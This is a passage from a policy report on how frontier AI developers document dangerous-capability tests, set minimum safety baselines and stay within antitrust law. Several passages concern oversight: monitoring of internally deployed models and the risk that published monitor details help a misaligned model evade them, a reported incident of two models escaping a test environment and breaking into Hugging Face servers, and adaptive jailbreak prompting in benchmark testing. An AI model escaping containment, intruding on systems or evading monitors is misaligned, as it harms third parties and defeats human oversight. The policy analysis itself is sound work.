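Of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, and eight of those were fully met. Reports on individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. A company could have improved its report considerably by copying what its rivals already did.

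The reports were inconsistent even where the companies used versions of the same benchmark. All three included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

Google left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how close it was to an expert. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model.

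The same difference in format may have hidden a real improvement in OpenAI's report, where o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which they must find every correct answer, and when SecureBio used it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about this comparison, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. But OpenAI had stated which format it used, so outsiders could identify the difference.

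None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria. The researchers single out three of them:

- No report gave an example question from a benchmark. This matters most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether they called for simple facts or for planning.
- No report described elicitation in full, so readers couldn't judge how close the scores came to the model's real limits.
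- No report stated concretely what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how they would add up to a higher risk rating.

Security concerns and commercial value may explain some of the missing detail. But security is a weak excuse for leaving out every example question, since a developer can black out the name of a virus and still show how hard the question is. OpenAI did this in an earlier study.

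The study covers three reports from one spring, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The study is good evidence that competitors with similar commitments documented similar tests differently, but it can't show how well developers report in late 2026.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Reporting more detail makes a test easier to check, but it can also help an attacker. A report may reveal dangerous knowledge directly, which biosecurity specialists call an information hazard, or draw attention to a promising route to a weapon, which they call an attention hazard. Because of these risks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers.

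| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, who took part, models tested, example tasks, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
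| 3 | Only those who need it to manage the risk, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, biological training data, and private test sets |

The tiers are general advice, and an item can move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. For instance, a developer would normally name the models it tested, but not if that would point attackers to a model with an unfixed weakness. It could share details of the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

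The Frontier Model Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to do harm. If the model has the ability, a developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for security, but the public would get the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Readers might also learn to treat a sudden lack of detail as a warning.

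STREAM and the Forum's tiers agree on much, including redacted examples. They differ most on elicitation, the methods developers use to enhance a model. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish these methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests that a developer might publish only the hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. STREAM requires much more than this for full credit, unless an independent body has seen the sensitive parts.

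Even when the members agreed on what to disclose, they did not always disclose it. The Forum published its tiers on 18 March 2025 and recommended that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with hazardous parts removed. Three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, left such questions out of the reports they published over the next few months. The advice was preliminary and not binding, and reports already in preparation may have been hard to change.

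### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is part of the transparency chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, or "downstream providers", meaning companies that build the model into their own products.

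Downstream providers should receive their items on the form without having to ask. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The form has no column for the general public, so a company can complete it without publishing anything.

The form's items include the model's architecture, parameters, input and output types, distribution methods and licence, according to *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Act's lists, on which the form is based, also cover the training data. Only the list for the authorities includes the computing power used for training and the model's energy consumption. Signatories commit to providing the minimum information but may use their own document instead of the form.

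Most of this would help a software company decide whether it can use a model. The form is closer to the original model card than to a 200-page system card, and it does not replace a report on dangerous capabilities. The code covers the most serious risks in a separate chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

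### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

STREAM covers one kind of test in detail, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a much wider range of topics, from training data to the number of people who use a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, which came out in December 2025 and scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

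The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, collected public information if a company didn't provide one, and let companies respond to the scores.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies usually disclosed that they had tested their models for abilities and risks, but they disclosed less about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

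Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but gain little from high ones. If so, publishing a ranking could push the lowest scorers to improve without encouraging the others to do the same, but five similar scores are weak evidence for this explanation. IBM's result suggests that near-complete disclosure is commercially possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

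The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but these figures are not directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began accepting new information directly from companies, which accounted for much of the rise. In 2025 they changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre that helps run the project. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

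Some of the decline was still real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for training, but in 2025 it did not. Rankings within a year are also less affected by harder indicators, since every company faces the same ones. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI took the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

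### Models used inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but their own staff may already have used it for weeks or months. An internal model can write code for its successor, generate training data or help evaluate other models. If it behaves badly, the harm could begin before the public knows the model exists.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures for such models. They include any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, even if customers can use it too, because the risk comes from the access it has. Their list has four parts:

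- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skills, and how much of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
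- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what the company plans to do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU code requires some model reports to describe how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither specifies which facts a developer should disclose about the deployment itself.

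Their proposal carries risks. Figures on internal computing could reveal a company's research plans, and news that one developer had moved much of its capacity to automated research might push rivals to do the same. Details of the monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. The researchers therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that a company's reputation could still suffer if those readers dislike what they learn, which may be the hardest obstacle to a voluntary version.

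Anthropic showed that some disclosure before release is possible when it published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased. It also disclosed that staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues propose making disclosure of test scores before release regular, with an update after every major internal change to a model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that the two benchmarks they suggest may already be close to saturation.

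### Does a complete form mean good testing?

A developer could test a model with twenty easy questions that have little to do with making a weapon, document the test perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if its tests or conclusions are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Officials and customers may do so anyway, because a score is easier to read than a system card.

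The argument for a common format is that it lets outsiders find flaws in what companies report. Outsiders could do this for o3's virology score because OpenAI had named the question format and SecureBio had results from another one, but they had nothing to check for Anthropic's 33 private questions. Disclosure is also more useful when several companies report the same items, since a missing human baseline is easier to notice when two rivals have included one. Someone still has to check the reports, though, and Reed and colleagues published their checks months after the models had gone on sale.

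A documentation format is weakest when a developer leaves tests out altogether. STREAM's reviewers score the tests in a report, so a company that ran ten tests and described only the six most reassuring could score as well as if it had described them all, or even better if the other four were poorly documented. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting proposal, includes questions aimed at this problem, such as whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, who received the results and when, and what legal or strategic reasons kept any of them private.

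It also suggests that a developer write down its plan before testing and publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code. Outsiders can then confirm that the plan they eventually see is the original and compare it with the published results. Without access to the company's own records, they still can't detect a test that was never in the plan or verify the hours the developer reported spending on elicitation.

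## How is a minimum baseline set?

A group can set a minimum baseline, or floor, in four main ways. It can write down what most developers already do, compare each developer with a reference system, work back from a level of risk it finds tolerable, or negotiate until enough members agree. Groups usually mix these methods, because somebody still has to adopt a floor even when it comes from measurement.

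### Writing down what most developers already do

The best starting point for this method is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first edition, from August 2024, compared three safety frameworks. The December 2025 edition compares twelve and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
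| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A plan to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of abilities in tests | 7 |

The minimum baseline depends on how many companies the group counts as "most". If an element must be shared by all twelve companies, the baseline has three elements, and no company has to define a dangerous ability or test for one. If nine companies are enough, the baseline has seven elements. If a simple majority is enough, it includes all nine elements.

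Companies accept such a floor easily because others have already shown that it is workable. The usual failure is that the group makes current practice the standard, whether or not it is good enough. Counting also hides large differences. In the framework surveyed, Anthropic commits to a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, while Cohere gives its chief scientist the final say on whether a product is ready. METR counts both as accountability. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes manipulation and misaligned models, Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination.

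Companies with a biology threshold don't all measure a model's help from the same starting point. OpenAI's "High" level compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's definition specifies no comparison. Requiring every developer to have a biology threshold would not change any of these definitions.

The record also goes out of date quickly. The survey describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.1.

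### Measuring against a reference system

AILuminate, the chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, grades each system by comparison with others. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how version 1.0 works:

1. MLCommons defines twelve categories of hazard. They include violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, defamation, and medical or legal advice without a warning to consult a professional.
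2. Contractors supply 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and the other half form a confidential official test with 1,000 prompts per category. Some imitate users who ask for harmful help directly, and others imitate users who know simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher.
3. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no further conversation.
4. Several AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the exact mix of judges secret so that developers can't build the same judges into their products to get a perfect score.
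5. MLCommons divides the chatbot's percentage of violating answers by that of a reference system, and converts the ratio into a grade.

To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It then uses the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers violate the rules |
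| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

A hypothetical chatbot gives 360 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 3%. The two best small open systems have rates of 1.2% and 1.5%, so the reference rate is 1.5%. The chatbot's ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, and its grade is Fair. To earn a Good, it would need fewer than 270 violating answers. If two new small systems have rates of 0.8% and 1.0% a year later, the unchanged chatbot's ratio rises to 3 ÷ 1.0 = 3, and its grade falls to Poor.

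The standard can therefore rise without a new negotiation. If the prompts stay the same and older systems remain eligible, a new small system can only lower the reference rate or leave it unchanged. The standard is also achievable, because at least two small open systems always earn a Good or better.

Its main weakness is that a good grade doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes that the grading is relative, "not an absolute measure of safety". If every small open system handled some hazard badly, a chatbot could earn a Good by doing equally badly, because only the top grade has a fixed limit.

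The grades are also uncertain. The AI judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe, though the same bias in the reference score cancels much of the effect. The margin of error can span more than one grade. Fixed prompts are also a weak test of how a model would withstand a determined attacker. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adapting them to the target.

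AILuminate does not require any particular grade. It would become a floor if, say, a government refused to buy chatbots graded below Good.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

A group can instead decide how much risk is tolerable, estimate how much risk a model adds, and require safeguards that reduce the added risk to the tolerable level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a catastrophic attack. It expects 50 people a year to try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. Without safeguards, the yearly chance is about 50 ÷ 10,000, or 5 in 1,000. The safeguards must therefore stop at least four in five of the attempts that would have succeeded.

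Only this method links the floor directly to harm, but the result depends on inputs that nobody knows well. For example, if 500 people try instead of 50, the safeguards must stop about 98% of attempts. Whoever estimates these inputs therefore largely sets the floor. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers have no agreed way to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. It said that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

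A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and publish them within six months. This would stop developers from choosing their own estimates. The agencies would still have to make estimates themselves, and six months is a short time to settle questions that the developers' specialists have left open.

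### Negotiation and the voting rule

Most industrial standards come from negotiation in private committees. Yates and Murphy trace the practice to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. Committee members can point out unworkable requirements before they become rules, as experts did for STREAM. Companies are also more likely to follow a rule they helped write. But the most reluctant member may decide the outcome.

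That member's power depends on the voting rule. In this invented example, five firms spend 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 hours on expert testing of each new model. Each firm votes for any minimum at or below its own hours and against any higher one.

| Rule | Highest floor that can pass | Firms that must do more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 20 hours | None |
| Four of five | 40 hours | The 20-hour firm |
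| Simple majority | 60 hours | The 20-hour and 40-hour firms |

In general, if a baseline needs *k* votes to pass, the highest one that can pass is the *k*th-highest existing practice among the firms. If the vote must be unanimous, the firms can announce a common standard without any of them changing what they do.

Adding members can also change the floor. Suppose the group gives votes to two outside experts who support any floor up to 100 hours. A majority is now four of seven, so the experts and the two most careful firms can pass a 100-hour floor. Under unanimity, the floor stays at 20 hours however many such experts join.

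Committees often work somewhere between these rules. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus as more than a simple majority "but not necessarily unanimity", and requires an effort to resolve objections. But an outvoted company can leave a voluntary group, so a majority can raise the baseline only as far as reluctant members will tolerate, unless they would lose customers or legal protection by leaving.

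### Why an industry may set its floor too high

The five firms always oppose a higher minimum baseline, but some companies may want one because it removes competitors. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), by the economist Hayne Leland, makes this argument using a model of markets in which sellers know the quality of their product but buyers do not.

Buyers in such a market pay for the average quality they expect. The best sellers usually have the highest costs, so they may leave if the price is too low. Average quality then falls, and more good sellers may leave. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, which raises average quality and the price, and can bring the best sellers back.

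Leland's model has a continuous range of sellers, but three invented firms can show the mechanism. Each can sell one unit. Firm A's product is worth 30 to buyers and costs 20 to make, B's is worth 70 and costs 45, and C's is worth 100 and costs 80. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average value of whatever is on sale. If all three firms sold, the price would be about 67, which is below C's cost, so without a standard C stays out of the market.

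| Minimum quality | Who sells | Price | Sellers' total profit | Total gain for buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| 70 | B and C | 85 | 45 | 95 |
| 100 | C only | Up to 150 | Up to 70 | 70 |

A floor of 70 is best overall. But sellers maximising their joint profit will choose 100, because C can then charge the keen buyer 150. This shuts out B, although the gap between its product's worth and cost is larger than C's. C could compensate B for leaving and still be better off. Leland concluded that an industry that sets its own minimum standard will probably set it too high.

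Later economists have qualified Leland's model. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard can do harm as well as good, but found that the results change if better sellers have lower costs. Healthcare Economist adds in a summary that certification would probably be better than a ban on low-quality sellers, since buyers could see the difference and still choose the cheaper product. A disclosure standard for AI has a similar advantage.

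Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, show that sellers may also have an incentive to enforce standards on themselves. This incentive weakens as the group gets larger and as checking its members becomes more expensive. There are few frontier developers, which favours self-regulation, but checking what a company did inside its own laboratory is expensive.

Leland's warning applies to AI most clearly when a rule has a large fixed cost. A 200-page report or a month-long laboratory study costs small and large developers about the same, but small developers have less revenue to pay for it. Leland's model fits less well when the people harmed aren't customers. Customers won't necessarily pay more for an AI model that is less useful to terrorists, so developers have little commercial reason to agree on strong protection against terrorist use. A joint standard could therefore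 be too burdensome for new companies and still too weak to protect the public, for example if it required expensive paperwork but set easy pass marks.

### Delay and the choice of a friendly body

Committees can also take too long to agree. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models a group whose members each sponsor a different technical proposal. In every round, the member with the best proposal offers it to the others, with concessions if necessary, and it is adopted only if they all accept. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve over time. Delay becomes wasteful when members profit from having their own proposal chosen and a member who makes concessions loses more than the others gain.

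Simcoe tested this on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces many internet standards, as companies became more involved between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the private sector's share of committee participants. To allow for ordinary delays, he compared proposed standards with documents that went through the same publication process without becoming standards. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to produce a standard, so the 30-point increase during the 1990s added about eight months to a typical one.

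A similar delay would matter more in AI, where a standard that names a benchmark could be out of date within a year. If a committee spent eight extra months choosing the benchmark, there would be little time left to use it. AI developers may also feel less pressure to agree, because ignoring a safety standard may save them money and doesn't carry the risk, as ignoring an internet standard does, that their products won't work with anyone else's.

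A company that dislikes one committee may be able to join another. In a 2006 model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, which Simcoe summarises, a company chooses the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade its customers. Demanding customers therefore limit how lenient that body can be. In AI, few customers can judge whether a test of biological-weapons risk was adequate, so a lenient body's approval might persuade them as much as a strict one's.

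### The Open Secure AI Alliance and open-weight models

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a possible rival to the Frontier Model Forum. It launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. The alliance formed days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

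The alliance's first proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for confidentially reporting incidents and near misses. It does not set rules for testing models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The foundation compares SAFE to NASA's voluntary aviation safety reporting system and says SAFE would apply equally to open and proprietary AI.

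SAFE's proposed minimum baseline consists mainly of deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security and legal limits. The proposal emphasises learning over enforcement, so a member might miss a deadline without penalty. The companies whose models caused the summer's best-known incidents are also not members of the alliance.

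The Frontier Model Forum's work on testing concentrates on what a model can do, while the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that security depends on the whole system around the model, including its tools, permissions and monitoring. A standard based on the Alliance's view would shift some of the burden from model developers to companies that build and run AI agents. The paper also argues that defenders need open models they can inspect, and invites members to help shape guidance for policymakers.

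The evidence is mixed on whether this is a case of firms choosing a friendly body. Hugging Face had been a victim of one of the incidents, and many of the other members sell or depend on computer security, so they have reasons of their own to want better reporting. The groups also overlap. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and contribute software to the alliance, and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a separate project on flaws in open-source software, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined alongside Nvidia and Red Hat.

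The sharpest conflict over who writes the rules concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and fix a weak safeguard after release. Open-weight developers can't do this for copies that others run on their own computers. If closed developers wrote their usual practices into the minimum baseline, open-weight competitors could be unable to comply, which is the kind of exclusion Leland's model predicts.

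*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter from supporters of open weights dated 24 July 2026, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but warns against "premature restrictions" that would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 original signatories. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, so the dispute is not simply between companies with open models and companies with closed ones.

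A minimum baseline can treat open-weight and closed models fairly without exempting either. Any developer can test a model before release, and an open-weight developer can also test for changes users might make later, as OpenAI did when it deliberately tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous. Requirements to monitor customers make sense only where the developer controls access. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports a broader exemption, under which American open-weight models are excluded from the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models. This spares open-weight developers a burden, but it leaves the models that are hardest to withdraw if something goes wrong without that check.

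### Raising the floor over time

All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include some plan for updates, but some plans bind the company more firmly than others. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, but not necessarily to change it. Google DeepMind promises an update at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Naver says only that it will keep updating its framework.

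An update can also weaken the minimum baseline. Magic, which builds coding models, requires further precautions for models that perform above a set level. It says it may raise that level if evidence shows that more capable models are safe, which would mean fewer models need the precautions. A joint standard should therefore state whether a review can weaken it and who must approve the change.

Reviews on fixed dates are predictable, but a dangerous ability may appear between them. A trigger ties a change in the baseline to an event, such as a serious incident or a test result. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, says it will define a more advanced threshold, with stronger protection, once a model reaches the current one. The EU code of practice similarly requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.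 A trigger works only if somebody runs the test and reports the result honestly, and the company that would face the extra cost often does both.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the group renews it. This suits requirements that name a particular benchmark, because the group has to confirm that the test is still useful. MLCommons does something similar with AILuminate, where companies that publish results from a retired version must label them obsolete. An expiry date would also suit an exemption, such as the one for open-weight models, because its supporters would have to justify it again as the models improve.

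Sunset clauses are riskier for the floor itself, because what happens when members can't agree determines who benefits from a veto. Suppose the five firms unanimously adopt a floor of 20 hours. If it stays in force until they all agree to change it, the least careful firm can keep it at 20 hours indefinitely. If it expires after two years, that firm can end it by refusing to renew it. But if the original agreement raises the floor by 10 hours a year unless all five vote to stop, any one of the more careful firms can keep it rising. The least careful firm could veto that schedule at the start, so the others would probably need to offer it something in exchange for agreeing, such as more time to comply or help with the cost of testing.

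## What may competitors lawfully agree on?

Rival developers can agree on terminology, report formats and tests with little legal risk, provided they work openly and leave one another free to do more. The risk is much larger if they agree to cut off a company that ignores their rules, or to jointly hold back training or releases. Agreeing on a minimum safeguard carries a risk between these two. Safety may be the real reason for an agreement among rivals or a cover for it, and antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, is strict about such agreements because companies can use them to raise prices, hold back products or keep newcomers out.

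### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

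Good intentions don't make price-fixing legal. If two developers agreed not to undercut each other in order to fund more safety research, a court could find the agreement illegal even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

Safety can also fail as a defence under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. Developers have a better chance if they can show that an agreement improves competition, for instance by letting customers compare models on a common test.

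Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue too. A friendly administration in Washington therefore can't remove the legal risk by itself.

### What the Supreme Court requires of private standards

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave approved ones a seal. It twice refused the seal to one burner, and gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The maker said that the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and that competitors had influenced the tests. Lower courts dismissed the maker's complaint because it showed no harm to the general public. The Supreme Court revived the case, holding that such a joint refusal is unlawful even if the victim is one small company.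 The Court objected to the refusal of gas, so an association can still test products and publish the results.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange, which had a legal duty to regulate, ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas securities firms. It gave the firms' owner no notice, hearing or reason. The Court said this would normally be an illegal boycott. Federal securities law could excuse joint discipline only to the extent needed to make that law work, and it didn't excuse punishing a firm without a hearing.

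A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its leading rival sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the code, and he helped draft a question to the subcommittee about such devices. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply implying that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe, and the rival's sales staff showed it to customers. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. An AI standards body would face the same risk if one developer's employee ruled on whether a competitor's safeguards met the standard.

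In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a widely adopted electrical code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They broke none of the association's rules. The steel companies argued that they had the same protection as people who lobby a legislature, since governments routinely adopted the code. The Court disagreed, and said private standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. A developer that packs a vote at a private standards body would likewise lack the protection it would normally have when lobbying NIST.

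### What the 2004 standards law protects

Congress passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act in 2004, extending an earlier law on joint research and production. Courts must now judge a standards body's work on a voluntary standard under the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times as much.

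To qualify, a body must have open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. The Act protects the body but not the companies that take part in it, and even a qualifying body can lose an antitrust case under the rule of reason. The protection doesn't cover price fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging cost or sales data that the work doesn't require.

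The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) probably wouldn't currently qualify, because it admits only frontier developers and only they sit on its board. Its members might be able to use the older part of the law, which gives similar protection to joint research and testing. Felstead thinks this would probably cover shared benchmarks and jointly designed attacks on models. But the protection applies to companies that make or carry out a contract, so an informal understanding might fall outside it. The law also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products.

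### The EU's four conditions

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- Any competitor in the affected markets can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent, so outsiders can follow planned, current and finished work.
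- Nobody has a duty to comply.
- Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these tests may still be lawful, but its drafters have to consider its actual effects. The third condition is awkward for a minimum baseline, which every participant must meet. The FMF's current guidance creates no such duty, but closed drafting could be a problem if the guidance became an industry standard. Inviting public comments, as the FMF did for its jailbreak scale, helps but isn't the same as letting competitors take part in the drafting.

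The four conditions apply to standards in general, so Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, is too narrow in describing sustainability standards as the only ones for which the EU has written a soft safe harbour. As Constantin notes, the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies now have to assess their own agreements, although they can ask for informal guidance on new questions.

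### Six possible agreements

The ratings below apply these rules to AI developers. They are judgements based on older cases about other industries, and the details of an agreement could change them.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Low | Every company remains free to test and sell as it likes |
| Reporting template | Low | Customers learn more, and companies still make their own product decisions |
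| Common test | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models, but rivals could rig the test or shut others out |
| Minimum safeguard | Contested | It limits which products the participants can sell |
| Refusal to deal with companies that don't comply | High | It resembles the boycott in *Radiant Burners* |
| Joint delay of training or release | Very high | It resembles a limit on output, which courts usually condemn outright |

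A reporting template becomes riskier if companies agree to disclose nothing beyond it. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The Court reasoned that buyers wanted the information and competition might have provided it. The template should also leave out prices and future release dates. The main protections for a common test are objective scoring, access for companies outside the group, and freedom to use other tests as well.

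An agreement on a minimum safeguard is the hardest to classify. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court observed that agreeing on a product standard implies agreeing not to make, distribute or buy certain products. If an open body recommends a filter that blocks advice on biological weapons, and each developer decides for itself whether to use it, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But if six developers promise one another not to sell any model without the filter, and makers of open-weight models can't comply, the arrangement looks more like exclusion.

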